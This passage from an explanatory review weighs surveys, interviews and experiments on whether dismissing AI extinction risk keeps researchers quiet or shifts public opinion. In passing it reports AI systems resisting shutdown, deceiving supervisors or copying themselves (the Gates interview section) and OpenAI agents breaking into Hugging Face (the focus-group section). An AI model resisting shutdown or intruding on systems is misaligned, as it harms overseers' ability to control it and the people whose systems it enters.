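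In the survey, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and about 16% more knew it a little. The abstract of Field's paper wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. The correct share is at least 37%, because the 63% whom Field counts as unfamiliar include people who had heard the name.

Field's count of safety researchers also needs correcting. He puts them at 9.3% of his sample, or about ten of 111 people, but the group's nine average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, such as 1.86 (13/7) and 4.29 (30/7), so they probably come from seven people. Most of his safety researchers were from one fellowship program in Cambridge, which also supported his study. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The gap is large, but seven people with such similar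 backgrounds can't represent a profession.

### Does ignorance cause skepticism?

Field's correlation of −0.23 is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for roughly 5% of the variation (the square of −0.23) in whether people think the risks are overstated. The comparison about switching AI off is more striking, but it relies on very few people. Only 23% of respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and the 15% of that group who agreed were about three or four people.

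The seven safety researchers alone could have produced much of the correlation. They are worried about AI and know the field's vocabulary from their work. If they rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher on the five-point scale than everyone else did, this would create a correlation of about −0.15, even if familiarity made no difference to the other respondents' views.

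People can know an idea without knowing its name. Field found that 51% of respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. At most 37% knew the term even a little, so at least 14% accepted much of the idea while hardly knowing its name. Vocabulary tests are hard even in people's own subject, since 43% of respondents were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a basic concept in machine-learning theory.

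The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts. A skeptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that worry comes from not understanding machine learning. Safety researchers should reject that inference, but then they have to be equally careful about inferring that a lack of worry comes from not understanding AI safety.

Field also directly tested whether reading a short text changed respondents' views. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts, then had them rate the nine statements again. Three of the texts were an explanation of alignment by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of several technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as the baseline, was a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk.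 Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing. Worry rose slightly after the reading, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect.

If a lack of information were the main cause of skepticism, giving people the information should reduce it. However, only 87 respondents got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the test would probably have missed anything but a large effect. Reading an excerpt for five minutes is also very different from knowing a literature for years. Some readers rejected what they read for reasons unrelated to unfamiliarity. One complained that the text would "extrapolate naively" from a set of data points. A safety researcher can answer that objection, but explaining the terminology would not resolve it.

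AI Impacts has better evidence on this point, because its 2023 sample was 25 times as large. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave risk estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. If most researchers were calm because of ignorance, the gap should be much wider. The result fits badly with the idea that most skeptics would change their minds if they looked into the subject, although the question measured thinking rather than reading, and people could have thought a great deal without meeting the best arguments.

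Where people work seems to matter less than one might expect. Karanam found that similar shares of academics and people in industry named existential risk as their biggest worry, so a financial interest in AI did not obviously make respondents less likely to name it. The exception is people who work in AI safety, who may well have had this worry before they took the job.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

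None of these figures shows whether worried researchers know how many colleagues agree with them, so they cannot test for pluralistic ignorance.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP). Samuel Bowman, who had warned about underclaiming the year before, was a co-author. In May and June 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, respondents said whether they agreed with about 30 controversial statements and predicted what percentage of the field's active authors would agree. One worry behind the survey was that young researchers might avoid a topic they consider important because they wrongly think the field doesn't value it.

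In one of the largest errors, respondents predicted on average that 47% would agree that scaled-up versions of existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. A researcher who doubted that scale was enough could easily have believed that about half the field disagreed with her, when a large majority shared her doubt. Respondents also overestimated their colleagues' faith in benchmarks and underestimated their interest in linguistics and other neighboring fields.

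This is the kind of pluralistic ignorance that Yudkowsky described, but here the skeptics underestimated how many people agreed with them. It gives some support to Salvaggio's impression that people who doubt the grander claims about AI feel more alone than they are. This probably happened because enthusiasts for scale were prominent and loud. A few loud skeptics could mislead people about AI risk in the same way.

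Narrow majorities of respondents agreed that AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers and that recent large models were significant steps toward it. A substantial minority found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The misjudgments that Michael and colleagues highlight concern scale, benchmarks and linguistics, not AGI or catastrophe.

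The 327 respondents who qualified were only about 5% of the field's active authors, and the organizers recruited many of them through Twitter and personal contacts. Respondents were predicting the views of all active authors, so any gap between their predictions and the results could partly reflect who took part. The survey is still some evidence against the claim that researchers who worry about catastrophe keep quiet because they wrongly think most colleagues disagree with them. Those who found a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible were a minority of respondents in 2022, so if they thought most colleagues disagreed, they were probably right.

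## Interviews, fieldwork and insiders' testimony

Researchers who say nothing about AI risk may fear ridicule, but they may also be unconvinced, too busy or bound by a contract. A survey with fixed questions rarely distinguishes between these reasons. An interviewer can ask people to explain their views and actions, and former employees can describe pressures that outsiders don't see.

### Conversations with researchers

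Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 86 AI researchers over Zoom in February and early March 2022, and the total later rose to 97. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Almost all the interviewees came from the 2021 author lists of two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. About two-thirds worked only in academia, 87 were men, and PhD students were the largest group. The invitation described a study of how researchers see AI's future and did not mention safety. Few people replied, which Gates says biased the sample toward friendly people.

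After some general questions, Gates asked when, if ever, people would build AI with the mental abilities to be a chief executive. Three-quarters of the interviewees said at some point that this would happen eventually. Most of those who said it would never happen couldn't see how current progress would lead to it, and some thought that intelligence or creativity depends on something special about human biology. Gates replied that evolution had produced human minds, and that human engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution. Of the 30 people who said at some point that it would never happen, nine also gave an estimate of when it might.

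The interviewees then heard an argument about alignment: highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. Many of those who disagreed expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work. Others said companies would test systems before release, designers would choose better objectives, or alignment did not have to be perfect. Some pointed out that people are not aligned with one another either. Gates answered that an advanced AI could have much more power than most people, and that its values could be far stranger than any person's because people share a biology and much of their culture.

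Interviewees were more resistant to the argument that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off, as in Russell's example of the coffee robot. They replied that designers would avoid creating the incentive, that people or other AIs would supervise the system, or that somebody could physically stop it. A few suggested not telling the AI that people could shut it down. Gates expected a capable system to work that out, and thought it might deceive its supervisors or copy itself onto the internet. But Gates conceded that the AI systems of the time did none of this, and some interviewees wanted to see examples in current systems before they would consider working on the problem. The shutdown experiments of 2025 later provided examples of this kind.

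Several of these objections resemble those LeCun made to Russell on Facebook in 2019. LeCun may have been saying what many of his colleagues already thought, or they may have picked up his arguments. The interviews can't show which, but ordinary researchers did give reasons for their doubts when asked.

Many of their opinions were also unsettled. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Thirty of the 55 who called it valid had not heard of AI alignment before, which is further evidence against the idea that people doubt the risk mainly because they don't know the field's vocabulary.

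Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are high figures for one conversation, but there was no comparison group, and several striking new AI models had come out in April and May. Interviewees may also have wanted to please an interviewer who plainly cared about the subject. Of the 58 who answered a question about whether they had changed their minds during the conversation, 24 said yes, but the interviewer tended to ask only people who seemed open to it.

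Only 55 interviewees answered a question about working on alignment themselves, and 13 of them were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. The others tended to say they had different priorities and skills, or were not at the forefront of AI. Gates adds that one researcher had tried long-term safety work and found it depressing to have no colleagues doing the same.

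Ridicule was not among the common reasons. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't matter, because the interviews included no standard question about it, and people may be reluctant to admit that mockery put them off. Much of the silence arose because most interviewees had not thought about AI 50 years ahead, and many assumed that governments, companies or other researchers were dealing with the danger. Interviewees also often complained about the public's fear of a Terminator, which may help explain why some practitioners sound impatient when journalists ask about extinction.

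One person, who was not the interviewer, sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody systematically checked the results. Small differences between the totals therefore mean little.

### Academic reputation

The clearest testimony about careers comes from *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022). While a PhD student, Marius Hobbhahn discussed AI safety over several years with between 100 and 200 academics, most of them PhD students he met through his university in Tübingen, Germany, and through European research networks. They knew that safety was not an established academic field and that working on it could leave them unable to publish or be taken seriously. Even those who agreed the problem was serious rarely changed their research. Many preferred to describe their existing work so that it sounded more like safety.

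This is evidence of career pressure, and the fear of not being taken seriously is close to a fear of ridicule. But it is a summary of what many people told one advocate, without counts or transcripts. Career pressure can also exist without ridicule, since being unable to publish is a problem for a PhD student even when colleagues are polite.

Postdoctoral researchers and professors were the most dismissive people Hobbhahn met. He suggests this was because their status depended on their current fields, they outranked him, and they had seen earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI come to nothing. He had spoken to only a handful of professors, though, and some seemed intrigued. In the Gates interviews, more-cited researchers tended to expect advanced AI sooner. Both findings may be right, since a person can expect AGI soon and still dismiss the danger, but together they give little support to the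 simple view that eminent people hold everyone else back.

Dismissive senior academics could still have a large effect. Hobbhahn points out that they review papers, decide on funding and influence the next generation, so it matters whether they consider the subject reasonable, even if they never work on it. His own reputation does not seem to have suffered. Parts of the European AI community came to know him as "the AI safety guy", and some people contacted him out of curiosity.

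Most of his listeners were more open than he had expected if he began with a technical problem, such as how to control a system or find out what it is doing. They were less likely to take him seriously if he began with extinction. He found that sending a blog post had little effect, while a paper got attention even before peer review.

Gates and Burns (2022) tested these preferences in a small pilot survey, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*. They showed 28 randomly selected authors from machine-learning conferences several introductions to AI safety, and asked how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. Participants preferred technical material written by and for machine-learning researchers. A series by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt did best. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did worst, though both were popular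 among effective altruists. Participants often complained that the material was philosophical or speculative, dwelt on fear, or lacked empirical evidence.

People who commented on the pilot survey saw two problems with this result. Steinhardt's series spends little time on AI risk and never explicitly claims that an existential catastrophe is possible, so the researchers may have liked it because agreeing with it meant believing less. Author, style and content also varied together. One commenter proposed showing the same essays under different authors' names to find out how much of the preference was due to status. Nobody had done this. Gates agreed that status probably matters, but pointed out that Gates's own talk had done well even though Gates is not an AI researcher.

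If researchers demand empirical evidence from a familiar source, some of what looks like contempt for AI risk may come from applying the same standard they apply to everything. That standard is sensible for most claims in machine learning, but it works less well for a danger that nobody can observe until somebody has built the system.

### The culture of the safety community

People who worry about AI risk face social pressures of their own. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes them as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. It traces their core ideas to effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. The paper examines four places where members form and pass on their beliefs: web forums and career advice,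 AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online forums about doing the most good and decides on a career in reducing AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. The same community shaped each of these decisions. They add that the community's members now work throughout technology companies, universities and policy organizations, and bring its assumptions with them.

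Much of this would also be true of a student who became an economist, since all research fields recruit young people and teach them what counts as a good question. The quality of the discussion depends on whether members can consider good objections and whether outsiders realize that several apparently independent opinions have a common source. The study supports the earlier warning about counting signatures, because a forecast, a research paper and a policy proposal may all come from people who learned the subject in the same forums.

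Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, spent heavily on the community's causes. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some of this money paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching to do research. She thought they saw it as an ordinary grant and did not ask what project was behind it.

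FTX then went bankrupt and its Future Fund dissolved. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community had disappeared by 2023. By 2024, she found that the community was "bigger than ever". Other funders remained, and ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to the subject, but people evidently did not hold these beliefs only because the Future Fund paid them to.

Fisher and Severini take the history back much further, to the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams used the growth of coal extraction to argue that technology accelerates by a fixed law, and he later predicted that progress would become almost vertical by 2025. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1983 that superhuman machines would transform humanity, and in 1993 he added that competition would drive people to build them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the pattern of acceleration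 to the whole history of the universe. Fisher and Severini argue that traces of this belief in a destined transformation survive in Bostrom's more careful work. This history gives readers good reason to check his arguments for hidden assumptions, but it doesn't show that his conclusions are false.

### How the community answers its critics

Safety researchers make some of the same criticisms. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes their community had made. The most common answers included relying too much on theoretical arguments, being too insular, putting people off with weird or extreme views, and not thinking independently enough. Some blamed the community for supporting the leading AI companies and so encouraging a race.

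The interviewees also disagreed about the danger more than McLean had expected. Seven accepted to some degree the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble current language models, and four thought it would be quite different. This is evidence against the view that the community has a single opinion. However, everyone in the sample considered AI an existential risk to some extent, so the interviews show disagreement among people who already share the main concern. Several interviewees criticized Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, but nobody from it was available to be interviewed.

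A different reply is that the community built its own institutions because academia suited the subject poorly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* partly agrees, arguing that by creating a separate intellectual world, safety researchers got rid of academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Hobbhahn found one such loss when he saw a large body of published academic work on interpreting neural networks and making them robust, which he thought safety researchers were sometimes reinventing.

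Members also argue about how to persuade people. After the pilot survey of reading materials, one commenter suggested introducing the least controversial ideas first and letting researchers reach the rest themselves. Another was alarmed and objected that the approach would work just as well for false beliefs, and the first commenter withdrew a reference to propaganda. The exchange was small, but people who cared only about recruitment probably wouldn't have had it.

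Insiders who criticize their own field can still suffer for it. In 2021 two early-career researchers published an attack on the methods of existential-risk studies. They said afterward that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish it and whether funders would withdraw support from them and their institutions. This is more direct testimony about the consequences of speaking out than anything in the Gates interviews, and those consequences came from people who were worried about existential risk. In what is almost a textbook case of pluralistic ignorance, about ten effective altruists who had written a long critique of their movement reported early in 2023 that each had arrived at most of it independently and learned only through conversation that many others agreed.

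Critics of the AI industry describe similar pressure from computer scientists. Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research organization Data & Society. They told Hendrix that several papers in the issue had been hard to publish because earlier reviewers considered them too negative about the computing community. Burrell said that people use the word "optimism" to shut down conversation. The earlier reviewers may have had better reasons for rejecting the papers than the contributors believed. The contributors also reviewed one another's work for the special issue, so its publication doesn't show that the rejections were unfair.

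Critics can also be dismissive. In the same interview with Hendrix, Metcalf called the community's vision of the future "so wrong, it's not even worth saying it's wrong". He gave some reasons in the same answer, including that the vision is too remote for anyone to plan or make policy for, but if LeCun's "B.S." discourages discussion, Metcalf's remark should too.

### Grants, equity and contracts

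People on both sides have a financial interest in what they say. A safety researcher whose grant comes from a funder that prioritizes existential risk could lose it by concluding that the risk is negligible. An engineer with shares in an AI company could lose far more if the public came to believe that the company's product might kill people. A professor with no money at stake may still be reluctant to admit that their life's work could be dangerous. Each of these pressures can affect who enters a field as well as what they say once there, so worry among safety grantees or optimism among company engineers doesn't show that money changed anyone's stated views.

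Funding can also determine which ideas lawmakers hear. Metcalf told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and he asked how much room this leaves for other views. He did not say that any fellow had misled a lawmaker. AI companies lobby too, so the fellowships may offset one financial interest with another and still leave out people who can't afford fellowships or lobbying.

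The best-documented restriction on speech came from an AI company's contracts. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, refused to sign, and said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the promise.

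The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns, and that some of them feared retaliation. They asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticize them, to create an anonymous channel to boards, regulators and independent experts, and to let employees go public if that channel failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

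This is direct evidence that people in a good position to know about the risks felt unable to speak freely, but it doesn't show that public dismissal of those risks was the cause. Altman had signed the extinction statement a year earlier, so OpenAI's leadership was publicly taking the risk seriously while the company's contracts discouraged former staff from criticizing it.

By July 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing it was probably safer than signing the 2024 letter, because it did not require anyone to expose an employer's secrets. Even so, his signature makes it hard to argue that employees of the leading companies still could not mention the subject.

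Jacob Coxon went further that September, when he resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans. His warning became part of the autumn's argument over slowing down. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Giving up money makes it more likely that he meant what he said, but doesn't make his forecast more accurate. His case also can't show how many colleagues agreed with him but stayed for the equity, or how many stayed because they thought he was wrong.

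Employees may also differ from outsiders because they see different things. Fisher and Severini quote Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told the US Congress in 2024 that people in public and policy discussions often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while scientists and engineers at AI companies pursue it as a serious goal. If she was right, dismissal misled people outside the companies more than it silenced people inside them.

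### Did dismissal silence anyone?

None of the interviews or testimony described here includes a researcher who intended to speak about AI risk, or to work on it, but gave up because a colleague or a famous practitioner had ridiculed the idea. Hobbhahn's academics, who fear not being taken seriously, come closest, but he doesn't connect that fear to anyone's public statements. The direct evidence is therefore thin, and there is much better evidence for other pressures, especially contracts, the need to publish, a lack of suitable jobs or research questions, and a lack of interest.

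Interviews are a poor way to measure how common these pressures are. People who keep quiet about a subject are less likely to agree to an interview about it, and those who resign publicly have, by definition, not been silenced. The 2024 letter had 13 signatories, which could mean that few employees felt restricted or that most felt too restricted to sign.

People are also unreliable judges of why they did something. A student who chose another field after her supervisor laughed at AI safety may blame the supervisor, though she might have chosen it anyway because she found the safety research vague. Another student may say the research was vague, when her supervisor's laughter made her look for faults in it.

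Even honest answers could hide the effect of ridicule. In the threshold example, ridicule directly deterred only one of the ten researchers, yet all ten stayed silent. If an interviewer asked them why, nine would truthfully say that nobody else had spoken. An interviewer who counted their answers would attribute only a tenth of the silence to ridicule, when ridicule had caused all of it. To detect this, a study would have to compare whole research groups and see whether people speak up less when their leaders mock the subject than when their leaders doubt it politely.

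## Experiments on people who hear the arguments

Experimenters can test whether an argument changes people's minds without asking them what did, by randomly choosing who hears it. If the people who heard it then differ greatly from those who didn't, the argument is probably the reason. Several tests of AI risk arguments lack this comparison. Nearly all of them also used members of the public, so they can help show whether warnings and doubts change public opinion, but not whether ridicule keeps researchers quiet.

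### Arguments with and without counterarguments

Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Grace published the results in September 2024 in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave their estimate again. Their initial estimates were high, with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%.

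In the first round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If the 28 who moved had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time (two-sided sign test). In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the mean rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The same test gives about 7% for this round, in which roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, so the evidence that the arguments alone raised worry is weaker than the evidence that worry fell when counterarguments were included.

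The published list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, includes some of these counterarguments. One of the ten arguments is that AI is dangerous because it is a powerful black box. The replies are that people have long used and improved biological products without deeply understanding them, and that a more dangerous AI might still not be dangerous enough to threaten humanity. People might respond very differently to skeptical replies like these than to an expert who dismisses the risk by just saying "B.S."

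The comparison is also seriously flawed because Grace and Young did not randomly decide who saw counterarguments. They compared separate rounds, and anything else that differed between the rounds could have contributed to the reversal. Small details of the poll also mattered. People changed their answers more often when they used a slider, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice, and gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons that included "<1%". Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did not check it carefully for errors.

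One of the eleven arguments was a control. Grace and Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only conclusion was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Two of the real arguments did worse at raising estimates, and participants rated the control the third most compelling of all. Individual answers could also be hard to interpret. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. With this much noise, a rise of 1.3 points is weak evidence of whether people followed the reasoning.

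The arguments that Grace and Young considered weakest did roughly worst, so the ranking was not completely random. The most effective arguments described familiar human processes going out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a dangerous new agent did less well. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, even though people who worry about AI risk use it constantly in public.

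### Articles and videos

Longer material seems to have a larger effect. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, showed 500 American and Dutch participants a news article or video about AI risk. According to *Paper summary*, their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. A follow-up, *AI x-risk in the news*, suggests that reputable outlets raise concern more, though the outlets' content also differed. Georgiadis had no control group, and people who answer the same question before and after seeing a warning can guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

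*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, did have a control group. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to that group or to one of three articles about AI risk: a frightening one, a hopeful one and one that moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised readers' perception of the risk most, although they found it less credible than the others. It increased the share who gave the risk the highest of seven ratings from 2% to 9%. With about 300 people per group, the study was much larger than Field's reading test on AI experts, which found no significant effect.

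All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it most, though the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. Support depended partly on whether readers thought regulation would work, so making the public more afraid of AI may not build much support for rules that people expect to fail. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without robust hypotheses. A commenter pointed out that each tone had only one article, so something other than tone could explain the result.

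### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He summarized the book's argument in about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues and people in AI safety, before the audience asked questions. Kestin asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

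*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom completed matching surveys before and after. They chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similar outcome if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54 of 89) did not change their answer.

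| How much they had already heard or read | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone (including one who had heard nothing) | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, perhaps because people who knew the arguments had already taken them into account. Newcomers may also have been easier to impress. The groups had similar estimates before the talk, but afterward the people who knew least tended to be the most worried. A single survey of this audience would therefore have shown a different relationship between knowledge and worry depending on whether people took it before or after the talk. In Field's survey of AI experts, greater familiarity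 went with more worry.

None of the ten experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. If each had been as likely to raise it as the people who had heard "a great deal", there would still have been about an 8% probability that none of the ten did, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The experts had also described themselves as such. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much people thought they had known.

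The audience was self-selected and already worried, and the matched sample leaves out half of those who came, so the event can't show how a typical American or a skeptical engineer would react. Some people may also have felt pressure to report more worry after listening to Soares, even though the survey was anonymous. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study. The audience vote at the 2023 Munk Debate, where LeCun was one of the debaters, has similar weaknesses.

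There was no control group, so nobody can tell how many of the 35 people who changed their answers would have done so anyway. The organizers could at least have surveyed a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half after it, so that nobody had earlier answers to remember. To isolate the effect of the talk's content, they would have needed to send some people to a different talk.

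The Harvard audience and the first participants in the AI Impacts poll both encountered counterarguments, but estimates rose at Harvard and fell in the poll. Soares could answer each objection at Harvard, whereas the poll left the objections unanswered. A reader of Grace's post suggested following each counterargument with a response, which would help show whether speaking last gives a side an advantage. If it does, a dismissal could have more effect at the end of a news article than in a debate where someone can reply.

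### Warnings and concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran a much larger test of the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They conducted three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward.

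Participants saw either five news headlines with their opening text or no headlines. Depending on the group, the headlines were about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style. The table shows how the answers of people who saw the existential-risk headlines differed from those of people who saw none.

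| What people rated | Study and scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
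| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the last seven differences is negative, though all of them should be if warnings about extinction made people care less about present harms. In Study 2, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce this result. In Study 1, the warnings made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause immediate harm, perhaps because bad news about one danger made other dangers more believable. In Study 3, where all participants rated every kind of outcome, they considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

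This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which worry about one danger pushes out worry about another. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time, because people in a survey can rate both dangers highly. The comparison group also read nothing. If stories about extinction replace stories about bias, the relevant comparison is between people who read each kind. Five headlines in one sitting also can't reproduce years of news coverage.

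### Which messages move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. It compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, each of 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random.

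Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It ranked worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, and its best position was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth and engaging less with dangers outside their own experience. The test doesn't check any of these explanations.

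Forced choices give only relative results, so a message about extinction could move many people and still lose to one about their children. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone might say on a theme. One strange message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health considerably, and an awkward sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's average too. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public and take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to make that theme look weak, though the result suits the campaign strategy they recommend.

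Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that an actual incident can make catastrophic risk from AI seem more plausible. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal Americans heard a script in favor of safety rules. The July version supported its case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

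Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. For the August version, it added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. A few focus groups can't separate the effects of these changes, so they don't establish that people ignore experts and respond to events. The three executives are also unusual experts because they sell the product they warn about, and listeners might have trusted an academic more.

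Participants in the first round supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If the wider public is similar, an expert could persuade many people not to fear extinction without much reducing their support for regulation. Engagious also tested an opposing script of optimistic claims, such as huge gains in health and food production, and participants did not believe many of them. This was the closest these focus groups came to testing the skeptics' side, but the script promised benefits rather than dismissing the danger.

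### When experts agree and when they don't

Climate researchers have done much more thorough studies of how people react to expert agreement. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99% of climate scientists agreed that people are causing climate change. At each level, participants reported their own belief and how skilled and how biased they thought the scientists were. Among the 847 people who received no other information, belief rose by an average of 0.24 points for each extra percentage point of agreement, or about 12 points between 50% and 99% agreement.

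Greater agreement also made people think the scientists were more skilled, which accounted for a substantial part of the effect, but more biased too. Both inferences are reasonable, because experts can agree because they have found the truth or because they share a prejudice. When hypothetical agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants lowered their belief in human-caused climate change. Orchinik and colleagues also found that a paragraph on the long history of climate science raised belief by a further 2.4 points, partly by making the scientists seem more skilled.

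By analogy, a famous practitioner who dismisses AI risk could reduce public concern by making experts look divided, even if nobody finds the dismissal persuasive. Listeners might also take the disagreement as a sign that AI researchers aren't very good at judging the danger. A group of safety researchers who all gave the same high p(doom) could instead look like a clique. These predictions are plausible, but participants in the experiment answered questions about hypothetical percentages and did not see a real argument between scientists.

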